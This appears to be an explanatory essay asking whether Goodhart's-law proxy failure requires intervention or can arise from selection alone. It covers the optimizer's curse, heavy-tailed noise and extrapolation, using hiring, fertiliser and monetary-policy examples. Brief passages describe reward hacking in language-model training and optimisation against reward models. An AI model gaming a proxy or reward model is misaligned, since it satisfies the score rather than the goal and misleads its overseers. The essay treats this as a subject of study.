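# Does proxy failure under Goodhart's law require an intervention, or can it arise within inference?

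## What do proxy failure, inference and intervention mean?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used as a proxy for a goal tends to stop tracking that goal once someone optimises the measure. It began as a remark about the money supply, made in 1975 by Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. People now apply it to exam results, hospital targets and the scores that engineers use to train AI systems. In the usual examples, someone acts on a system, as when a teacher drills pupils for the exam or a hospital discharges patients early to shorten the average stay. Some theorists hold that choosing by the measure is enough to cause certain failures, even if nobody acts on the system.

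Suppose an employer has 100 applicants for one job and wants to hire the one who will do the work best. The goal, G, is how well an applicant would do the work. Nobody can observe G in advance, so the employer gives everyone a test and hires the top scorer. The test score is the proxy, or metric, M.

Suppose the employer only picks among applicants whose scores are already fixed. The top score may still owe a good deal to luck, because a test never measures ability exactly. It may also be so unusual that past experience with the test is a poor guide to it. If the employer learned from staff who scored between 40 and 70 that higher scorers work better, it does not know whether the pattern holds at 98, a score someone might reach by taking the same test five times.

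More can go wrong once someone intervenes to change the scores. A manager can add ten points to a friend's result, the firm can coach applicants in test technique, and applicants who hear about the test can buy the answers. Each of these raises a score without improving the ability to do the job. Picking from the 100 people cannot do that, because it changes neither them nor their scores.

Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, makes a similar distinction with everyday examples. Height correlates with basketball skill, yet among the tallest people the best players are unlikely to be the very tallest, and this requires no intervention. Students who sit near the front of a class tend to get better grades, but if a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the relationship will probably disappear. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on seat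 position, students have a reason to change seats, and grades become a worse measure of learning.

### From monetary targets to any measure

Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. His paper there, which he reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), was about Britain's troubled experience after it changed its monetary policy in 1971. The law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

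These regularities were equations that predicted how much money people and firms would hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates. Until 1971 the Bank of England set direct ceilings on bank lending, and the big clearing banks fixed their interest rates by agreement. A reform called Competition and Credit Control then ended both. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. In eight of the ten, broad money (which includes interest-bearing deposits) outgrew the prediction by more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for narrow money missed by that much only twice. Hacche considered misspecified equations and badly estimated coefficients as explanations, but thought the most applicable was a structural change, in which the banks had begun to compete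 for large deposits and so made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, later identified a variable missing from the equations: the gap between banks' lending and deposit rates. The banks' agreement had pegged both rates, so the gap stayed constant throughout the data period and no one could have estimated its effect. After the reform, the banks narrowed the gap. At times in 1972 and 1973 it turned negative, and a firm could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again.

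This is good evidence that a relationship estimated under one set of rules can fail under another, but weaker evidence that pressure on a particular target causes the failure, since the reform changed the whole banking system at once. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, does compare the countries that adopted monetary targets, and reports that the breakdowns seemed worst for whichever aggregate the authorities had chosen. It also describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation.

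The law's wording became broader as it spread. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, in the form that most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She mentions neither control nor a controller. Campbell's law, a related claim about the corruption of social indicators, has spread in much the same way.

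Whether proxy failure requires an intervention depends partly on the wording of Goodhart's law. In Goodhart's own sentence, someone is trying to steer the economy, so an intervention is present almost by definition. Strathern's sentence can also cover a target used only to rank or choose, although writers disagree about whether a case without any feedback from the system should be called Goodhart's law. The question is open only on this wider reading.

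### Four kinds of failure

Most later work uses the division from Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which Manheim and Garrabrant expanded in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They use the term "regulator" for the party that holds the goal and uses the proxy to choose or act. In the example, the regulator is the employer.

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. The top scorer is probably able, and was probably lucky on the day as well.
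- Extremal Goodhart: selection reaches a region where the learned relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The employer learned what scores of 40 to 70 mean and then hires someone with a 98.
- Causal Goodhart: an intervention by the regulator breaks or bypasses the relation between proxy and goal. The employer coaches applicants in test technique, and afterwards the scores reflect the coaching.
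- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with different aims exploits the regulator's use of the proxy. An applicant who wants the salary buys the answers.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation, which is estimating within the range of one's data, and extrapolation, which is estimating beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the kinds of failure often occur together. The British episode is an example, because the authorities intervened and their intervention put the banks in conditions that no earlier data covered.

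In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of selection, the regulator picks a threshold c and admits only those states of the system whose proxy value is at least c. They argue that this alone suffices for regressional and extremal failure, which "require selection pressure, but do not involve an intervention". They specify that they mean an intervention "on the part of the regulator", which leaves open whether somebody else's intervention might be involved.

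### Observing a score and setting one

The claim depends on the distinction in causal theory between observing a value and setting it. To observe that M = m is to find a case whose proxy has the value m through its usual causes. To set M = m is to give the proxy that value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. E[G | M = m] is the average value of the goal among cases where one observes m. E[G | do(M = m)] is the average value when one sets m, in a notation the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced.

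Some invented numbers show how far apart these can lie. Let ability among the applicants follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and let the test add an independent error, also normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. An applicant who scores 80 stands 30 points above the average. Ability and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the best estimate credits ability with half of those 30 points:

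E[G | M = 80] = 50 + ½ × 30 = 65.

Now let a clerk draw an applicant at random and type 80 into the file. The applicant is as able as before, and

E[G | do(M = 80)] = 50.

A score of 80 was worth 15 points of expected ability as evidence. Typed in by the clerk, it is worth nothing.

The two quantities are sometimes equal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind speed, which depends on height above the ground. An engineer who puts a turbine at 80 metres can expect roughly the wind speed that others have measured at that height, because height affects wind speed and moving the turbine does not change that effect. The two quantities differ when the goal causes the proxy, as ability causes test scores, or when a third factor causes both. Garrabrant gives the example of a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller.

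He also gives a test for telling causal failure from the other kinds. Causal failure disappears if one samples a world where the proxy value is already high instead of making it high. He considers choosing among finished algorithms by their results on test inputs safe from causal failure, because the choice does not affect how any of the algorithms performs.

### What counts as intervention, and what as inference

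People use "intervention" to mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings. One is choosing an option, as when the employer hires the top scorer. With respect to M and G, hiring is selection, because it sets neither the score nor the ability of anyone in the pool, although it would be natural to call it an intervention in the hired person's life.

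Intervention can also mean setting a variable inside a model. An analyst can do this to calculate the effects of an intervention in the world without carrying it out, as in the calculation with the clerk, which used do-notation but changed nobody's file.

"Intervention" also covers changing something in the world, as when the clerk actually changes the file. This requires an actuator, which is any channel through which a system's output changes the world outside it. From here on, "intervention" on its own means that someone sets a variable from outside, and cases where the variable is set only within a model are labelled as such.

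"Inference" also has several meanings. In statistics it means estimation, as when the employer studies past staff to work out how scores relate to performance, then predicts G from M. It can also include a search over options, as when a program scores every candidate and returns the name of the highest scorer. In machine learning it means running a trained model, as opposed to training it, and "inference time" is when the model runs. The model's output may sit unread in a log or go straight to an actuator such as a payment system or a robot arm, so a process can be called inference whether or not it changes anything outside the model.

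An estimate can be wrong without anyone optimising anything. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, that error would not be a Goodhart effect, which occurs only when optimisation causes the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. A search does involve optimisation. Taking the best of 100 applicants optimises more strongly for the score than taking the better of two, but neither choice sets anyone's score. So if proxy failure can arise within inference, search is the place to look for it.

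### Two meanings of failure

Suppose the employer shortlists the ten applicants with the highest scores. With the invented numbers above, the correlation between score and ability is about 0.71 across a large pool. Among the top tenth by score it drops to about 0.38, because those scores lie close together and luck accounts for more of the differences between them. Yet the average ability in that top tenth is about 62, against 50 in the pool. Whether the proxy has failed depends on whether failure means tracking the goal less well among the chosen applicants or choosing applicants who are no better than a random draw.

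Proxy failure can mean that the proxy tracks the goal less well, or that less of the goal is achieved than under weaker optimisation. An employer who does worse by hiring the top scorer than by drawing a name from the top ten has suffered the second kind of failure, even if both methods beat a lottery among all 100 applicants.

Manheim and Garrabrant use both meanings. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship, which concerns tracking, but they introduce the subject as the point where further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful", which concerns the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has a formula for each meaning. Corr(G, M | M > m) is the correlation between goal and proxy among cases whose proxy exceeds a threshold m, and E[G | M > m] is the average goal among the same cases. Raising m represents optimising harder. There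 is no failure if the correlation stays positive and the average goal rises towards its maximum. Failure is weak if the average goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum.

Other papers use "weak" and "strong" differently. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses "strong" for a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top proxy values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "weak" for a correlation that shrinks to zero, so that more optimisation is useless, and "strong" for one that turns negative while the expected goal falls. Without a definition, "strong Goodhart" could therefore mean that the goal has dropped to its lowest possible value or only that it has begun to decline.

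A mistaken inference can come before any harm it causes. An employer who ranks the wrong applicant first makes the mistake at the ranking, but the harm comes only after the hire. If the firm cancels the vacancy that afternoon, the ranking does no harm but is still mistaken. The British reform followed the same order. Goodhart recounts that the Bank, in a paper sent to the Treasury beforehand, relied on a finding that imposing lending ceilings had had no statistically significant effect on broad money, and reasoned that removing them should have little effect either. He thinks this prediction might have held if the banks' agreement on interest rates had not ended at the same time. The Bank made the faulty prediction before the government adopted the policy, and the surge in lending that it failed to foresee came in 1972 and 1973, after the banks had started to compete.

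## Does choosing by a noisy proxy already produce failure?

Hiring the top scorer out of 100 changes nobody's score, but the hire will on average be less able than the score suggests and less able than the best person in the pool. The size of both shortfalls depends on how noisy the test is and, at the extremes, on how often the noise is very large.

### Picking the highest of 100 scores

Let M = G + noise, where G and the noise are independent and normal, and measure both from their averages so that each has a mean of zero. For normal variables like these, the average of G at a given score lies on a straight line. The slope of the line is the covariance of G and M (how far the two move together) divided by the variance of M. Since the noise is unrelated to G, the covariance is just Var(G), and the variance of M is the sum of the two parts:

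E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

When ability and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, so the applicant in the earlier example who scored 80 got credit for only half of the 30 points above average.

Suppose both variances are 1 and we choose the top scorer from a pool of 100. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so that is the average ability of the ablest person in the pool. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. On average, half of that is ability, about 1.77, and half is luck. In the points of the earlier example, the top scorer gets about 85 and has an ability of about 68, while the ablest person has an ability of about 75.

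The same calculation for other pool sizes gives these averages:

| Options | Top proxy score | Goal value of the top scorer | Best goal value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As the pool grows down the table, the gap between the top score and the top scorer's ability widens, and so does the gap between the person hired and the best person available. But the ability of the person hired also keeps rising, and it is always about 71% of the best available. An employer who cares only about the quality of the hire should therefore want as large a pool as possible.

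Among the top scorers, a noisy proxy tracks the goal less closely as selection becomes more extreme, though the decline is slow. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normal noise, the correlation eventually goes to zero. They call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If ε is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the goal, the correlation holds up until the selected share is as small as roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). When ε is a quarter, that share is about one option in 3,000.

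### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between the top score and its true value the optimizer's curse. Suppose they estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an executive who takes such estimates at face value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. An unbiased estimate's errors would average out to zero if the analysts repeated the exercise many times for the same investment. But picking the highest estimate favours overestimates, just as picking the top test score does.

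Their simplest case, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options, each worth zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 and gets nothing. With 30 options, the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2011), *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

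The executive in this example has not chosen badly, because all three options are equally good. The inflated estimate does harm only if someone relies on its size. For example, if going ahead costs 0.5, an estimate of 0.85 makes the project look profitable when the right decision is to do nothing.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the executive then often picks the best one. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, and their 2007 correction to the paper replaced a column of figures produced by a faulty simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the executive picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. When they lie two standard deviations apart, the executive picks the best option 92% of the time, and the average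 disappointment is still 0.21.

Unbiased estimates can mislead in a predictable direction. An estimate is unbiased if its average for a given true value, E[M | G = g], equals g. But an executive making a decision knows the estimate and not the true value, and so needs E[G | M = m], which is only m/2 in the example with equal variances. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning".

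### Shrinking the estimates

Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence. Before looking at the results, the analyst writes down a prior, which is a distribution for how valuable options of this sort tend to be, along with a judgement of how noisy each estimate is. Bayes' rule combines the two, and the executive then ranks the options by the resulting averages. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is normal, the corrected value is

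estimate / (1 + noise variance).

Correcting for noise can change the choice as well as the forecast. If one option has an estimate of 3 and a noise variance of 3, and another has an estimate of 2 and a noise variance of 1/3, the correction reduces the first estimate to 3/4 = 0.75 and the second to 2/(4/3) = 1.5. The second option is therefore the better choice, despite its lower original estimate.

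A reader who commented on Muehlhauser's post made the same point with a small game. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. One label reads 50 and has no error. The other nine each have an error equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of those labels reads 60. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box labeled 60 got five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 held.

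If all the estimates are equally noisy, as with the 100 test scores, the correction multiplies every score by the same fraction and doesn't change their order. The employer hires the same person but expects an ability of 1.77 instead of 3.55. This removes the surprise, but the hire's ability is still 0.73 below that of the most able applicant, because the scores don't contain the information needed to find that person.

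The correction depends on accurate estimates of the noise and the prior. In the example with estimates of 3 and 2, the ranking flips only if the noise variance of the first option exceeds 1. An analyst who puts it at 0.5 would correct the 3 to 2 and still choose that option. Several of Muehlhauser's commenters asked where the prior comes from, and one worried that a bad prior could hide old mistakes. A partial answer is to estimate the prior from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler's paper and one that the blogger published a year later both do this, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. For example, if test scores have a variance of 2 and the employer knows that noise accounts for 1, ability must account for the other 1. But the outcome of extreme selection depends on how often the noise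 takes extreme values, which is harder to learn from a pool of ordinary size.

### When extreme scores are nearly all luck

Values of a normal variable become rare very quickly as they get further from the mean. Kwa and Thomas (2023) point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. A very high total of ability and luck therefore usually contains a good deal of each.

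Heavy-tailed distributions behave differently. Their probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and power laws are the standard example. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is enormous, it is usually because one of them is enormous. If the noise is heavy-tailed and the goal is not, a huge score is almost always due to huge noise.

A small model shows the effect. Half of a large set of options are worth +1 and half −1, so a random draw is worth 0 on average. The regulator keeps every option whose proxy reaches a bar t, which takes noise of at least t − 1 for a good option and t + 1 for a bad one. The table gives the average goal value of the options kept under three kinds of noise: a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a power law in which the noise is at least 1 and exceeds x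 with probability 1/x³. All three have standard deviations close to 1.

| Bar | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

With normal noise, a good option is about 32,000 times as likely as a bad one to clear a bar of 5, and the advantage grows as the bar rises. With exponential noise, the advantage is about 7.4 to 1 at every bar in the table, so raising the bar removes the same proportion of good and bad options. With power-law noise, the advantage disappears as the bar rises. At a bar of 10, the good option needs noise of 9 and the bad one needs 11, so the good option is less than twice as likely to clear it. At a bar of 100, the difference between needing 99 and needing 101 hardly matters, and the surviving options are close to a random sample. The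 decline begins before selection becomes extreme, since a bar of 2 keeps about half the options and a bar of 5 keeps the top 1%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of the same form for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exponential noise gives what they call the weak law, where the expected goal rises to a plateau and further optimisation is useless. Power-law noise gives the strong law, where the expected goal rises, then falls sharply to the average it had before any selection. As it falls, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers becomes negative, because power-law noise that exceeds a high threshold tends to do so by an amount proportional to that threshold. Options with a low goal value need more noise to reach a given proxy score, so those that reach it tend to overshoot by more and get the highest scores.

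Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give general conditions under which the goal returns to its average:

- The goal and the noise are independent, and the goal has a finite mean.
- The noise is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. For very large x, the sum of two independent draws is twice as likely to exceed x as a single draw is.
- The goal's tail is lighter than the noise's by more than a linear factor. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(G > t) / P(noise > t) goes to zero as t grows.

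Under these conditions, E[G | M ≥ t] approaches E[G] as t goes to infinity. The proof splits the possible goal values into ranges and shows that none of them can shift the average much when t is large. For ordinary goal values, the tail of the noise is so flat that selecting for M ≥ t barely favours one value over another. An enormous goal value could reach the threshold with almost no help from noise, but enormous noise is so much more common that such cases have little effect on the average. Goal values in between would need large noise as well, and that combination is rarer than a single extreme value.

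They also prove a converse. The expected goal grows without limit if the goal has a finite mean and no upper bound, and if the noise is independent of the goal and its tail falls fast enough that P(noise > t + 1) / P(noise > t) goes to zero as t grows. Normal noise meets the tail condition, but exponential noise narrowly fails it.

If the goal value and the noise are independent, selecting by M = G + noise can never do worse on average than a random draw, a result Kwa and Thomas leave as an exercise for their readers. An option with a higher goal value needs less noise to pass the threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass. Harder selection can still do worse than moderate selection, as the power-law column shows.

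There is little evidence on whether real proxies have heavy-tailed noise. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, programs that learn to predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used one of them to score another 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed noise but do not prove it, and the sample could have missed rare extremes. Kwa and colleagues then searched for high-scoring strings and did not find rewards large enough to cause the collapse. However, they think the errors of such models are unlikely to be independent of the goal.

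### When the error depends on the goal

When the measurement error depends on the goal, even mild noise can do harm. In a variant of the small model, the regulator measures the good options exactly, but its measurements of the bad ones carry an unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Over the whole set, the proxy still correlates strongly with the goal, at about 0.82. A bar of exactly 1 keeps all the good options and a few bad ones with large positive errors, for an average of about 0.96. Any bar above 1 keeps only bad options, so the average falls to −1, compared with 0 for a random draw.

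The example is artificial, but its pattern is plausible. Kwa and Thomas expect complicated research plans to vary more in true value and to be harder to rate than simple ones. They add that dependence between a plan's value and the error in its rating can sometimes help, as when a good plan comes with a proof that a machine can check.

Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of the goal, yet selecting for ever higher proxy scores raises the expected goal only up to a limit. The goal is standard normal, and the proxy equals the goal except where the goal lies between −1 and 1, where normal noise with a variance of 4 is added. Very high scores then come almost entirely from options in that range. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected goal goes to 0 in the limit, but it should approach 1, because the higher the score, the more the options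 that reach it are concentrated near the top of the range. Their point still holds, since the expected goal would have grown without bound if the noise had been independent of the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every goal value, but a thicker tail for worse options. As selection by the proxy becomes more extreme, the expected goal goes to minus infinity. An evaluator who checked only that the proxy was unbiased and equally accurate for good and bad options would miss the problem.

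Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and work out two cases. In one of them, goal and noise are jointly normal and may be correlated. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for that of the noise and c for their covariance. If a is greater than b, then for high thresholds

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The fraction is positive, so the goal keeps rising with the threshold while its correlation with the proxy goes to zero. They call this "benign". If the condition on the variances fails, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, it is −0.25, and a higher score predicts a lower goal. But this is true before any optimisation, so optimisation cannot have caused the failure.

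Their other case has an exponentially distributed goal with a mean of 1 and heavy-tailed noise that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Stronger selection drives the expected goal toward zero, its lowest possible value. If the noise exceeds x with probability 1/x², a threshold of 20 brings the average goal down to about 0.0025. A lighter tail makes the decline faster, the opposite of its effect in the independent case. They built this single example for the purpose and prove no general result about heavy-tailed noise that depends on the goal. The example does show that the shape of the noise alone does not determine the effect of selection.

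### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

Some readers of Garrabrant's taxonomy object that the regressional kind does not belong in it. They argue that imperfect measurement obviously leads to imperfect selection, a pattern statisticians have long called regression to the mean. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses under pressure, and in the normal model no regularity collapses. An extra point of score predicts half a point more ability among both average applicants and those at the very top. The correlation between score and ability does fall among the top scorers, but it would fall in any narrow band of scores, including one around the average.

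Manheim and Garrabrant nevertheless call this kind "the most fundamental" because they think nobody can avoid it. They argue that any inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail. They concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

Selecting on a noisy proxy always favours lucky noise to some extent, but the extent can be negligible, which weakens the argument from unavoidability. If the goal is heavy-tailed, as the profits of new companies may be, and the noise has a much lighter tail, goal and noise swap roles in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. The noise then returns to its ordinary average at extreme scores, and the winner is about as good as it looks. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise find that the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers tends to 1 when goal and noise both follow power laws and the noise has the lighter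 tail.

One could meet the objection by counting as failure only the loss beyond what imperfect measurement makes inevitable. In the normal model with equal noise there is no such loss, since taking the top score is the best anyone can do with the scores alone. On this narrower definition the objectors are right about the textbook case but wrong about others that fit the same equation, M = G + noise. Picking the estimate of 3 over the estimate of 2 gives up 0.75 that a better reading of the same evidence would have gained. In the small model with power-law noise, an option that scores just over 2 is worth about 0.98 on average and one that scores 100 is worth about 0.04, so a regulator who insists on the highest score loses nearly everything that moderate selection had gained. In that model, choosing higher scores is enough to make the regularity between score and value collapse.

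## Can harder selection among fixed options make the result worse?

Noise that is independent of the goal can cancel the gains from selection, but the result is never worse on average than a random draw. Kwa and Thomas call even the loss of all those gains catastrophic in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. A regulator can do worse than a random draw by choosing options so unlike the familiar ones that the proxy no longer predicts the goal as it did. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this problem, called extremal Goodhart, into two forms. In model insufficiency, a single relation between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned only a simplified version of it. In a change of regime, the relation changes beyond some point.

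### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a grain merchant wants to buy one of several fields of ripe wheat. The goal, G, is how much more wheat the field will yield than an unfertilised one. The merchant knows only M, the number of bags of fertiliser the farmer spread on each acre. Fertiliser helps wheat up to a point and then harms it, and in this invented example G is exactly M − M²/10.

The merchant has only bought fields that got between 0 and 2 bags. Over that range the line 0.07 + 0.8M is off by at most 0.07, so the merchant concludes that every extra bag adds 0.8 to the yield.

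| Bags (M) | Yield the line predicts | Actual yield (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 4.07 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 4.87 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 6.47 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 8.07 | 0 |

If the fields on offer go up to 10 bags, the merchant picks the one with 10, expects about 8.1 and gets nothing. The best choice would have been the field with 5 bags, worth 2.5. If the fields are spread evenly between 0 and 10 bags, even a random pick would have yielded about 1.7 on average.

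The error comes entirely from extrapolation. M contains no noise, and the merchant changes nothing, because the fertiliser is already in the ground. Spreading it personally would have given the same result, provided the farmers chose their doses without regard to the soil, since E[G | M = 10] and E[G | do(M = 10)] are then both zero. The wrong prediction about heavily fertilised fields would not have harmed a merchant who picked at random from fields with 0 to 2 bags. It harms this one because searching for the highest M selects the fields where the prediction is worst.

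If yields followed the curve exactly and the merchant knew it was quadratic, three fields would be enough to recover it. Real yields also vary for other reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 across fields, the merchant would need records of about 1,100 fields before the estimated bend in the line was twice its standard error. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a limited range of data makes the exact form of a relation hard to detect, even when the same relation holds outside the range. They add that this often happens in machine learning through underfitting, as when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region.

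### A different relation beyond a boundary

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate a change of regime with two examples about wind. In one, a gauge reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Its readings therefore predict damage well up to that speed and badly beyond it, so someone who ranks storms by their readings will underrate the worst ones. In the other, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects airflow. Someone who learned the relation within the layer perfectly could still mispredict wind speed at a site above it.

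Their simple model has G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is greater than a. Let a be 10, x be 0 and y be −4. An option with M = 10 then has G = 10, one with M = 11 has G = 7, and one with M = 14 has G = 10 again. The option with the highest M is therefore worse than one at the boundary only if its M is above 10 and below 14. In other changes of regime, G does not recover as M rises further. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the case of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres. Height helps in basketball, but Wadlow's was caused by a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so a coach who picked players purely by height would have chosen someone who could barely play.

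More data from the familiar range can fix model insufficiency, as it could for the merchant, but it cannot reveal a change of regime that begins outside that range. Someone who has only the familiar data often cannot tell which of these problems they will face. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues similarly that AI developers cannot locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, because finite data are consistent with many predictors besides the correct one. The argument assumes that nobody has a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal. A merchant who knew from agronomy that the curve was quadratic could estimate the turning point at 5 from enough records, without ever seeing a field with more than 2 bags.

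*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in the training of language models. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the scores of such outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

A longer list does not always lead into such a region. Drug chemists use docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, to choose which molecules to test in the laboratory. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search of 7 million molecules with one of 2.6 billion. The larger search found molecules with better docking scores, and these also bound the receptor more strongly in the laboratory. Some of them activated or suppressed the receptor at low concentrations, while none from the smaller search had a measurable effect of that kind.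 The comparison is weak because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search, but they found no sign that the harder selection did harm.

### When the possible options run out

In another of Garrabrant's examples, the limit on what is possible causes the failure. He takes a normal distribution in which proxy and goal are correlated and discards every point more than a certain distance from the centre. Suppose that before this cut the proxy M and the goal G each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and that only points with M² + G² < 9 can exist. The cut removes fewer than 3% of the points, so someone looking at an ordinary sample would hardly notice it.

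A regulator draws several points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value, M. The table shows how much a point is worth at each value of M.

| Proxy value | Share of points above it | Average goal at that value | Highest goal possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 7 | 0.80 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1 in 85 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.28 | 1.66 |
| 2.75 | 1 in 37,000 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| 2.9 | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.58 | 0.77 |

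At first, drawing more points raises both M and G for the selected point. But at M = 2.9, M² is 8.41, which leaves at most 0.59 for G² under the limit of 9, so G cannot exceed 0.77. As the number of draws grows without limit, the selected point approaches M = 3, where G has to be 0. The regulator's result then depends on the shape of the boundary and no longer on the correlation.

Without the cut-off, the average goal at a proxy value m would be 0.8m for every m, and only the regressional shortfall would remain. Garrabrant uses this contrast to separate the two kinds of failure. In this example the average goal declines slowly, taking about a million draws to fall to 0.58. The limit is no worse than a random draw because the region is a circle around the average point. If the region's furthest tip in the direction of M lay at G = −1, a long enough search would bring the goal down to −1.

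*Constructing Goodhart* argues that in practice most systems already sit at such a boundary. Its example is the old story of a Soviet nail factory that officials judged by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. If a change improves one of these and harms none, everyone at the factory agrees to it, so the easy improvements have usually happened already. The factory is then at a Pareto optimum, where it cannot improve one measure without worsening another. To make more nails, it must now make them smaller or weaker. This may still help for a while if the factory was making too few, but eventually the losses outweigh the gains.

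### A proxy that leaves something out

In the examples so far, failure surprises someone who does not know the curve or the boundary. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a failure that requires no uncertainty. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so not every combination is feasible, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person has a robot improve the world but gives it a proxy that measures some of the attributes perfectly and omits the rest.

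They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have finished optimising.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. No value can go below zero, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. It leaves out diversity, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each,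 so true utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, it may pass through the best possible state, where all four values are 5 and true utility is 20. But the proxy can still rise from 10 to about 14.1, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. True utility is then also about 14.1, which is lower than the initial 16.

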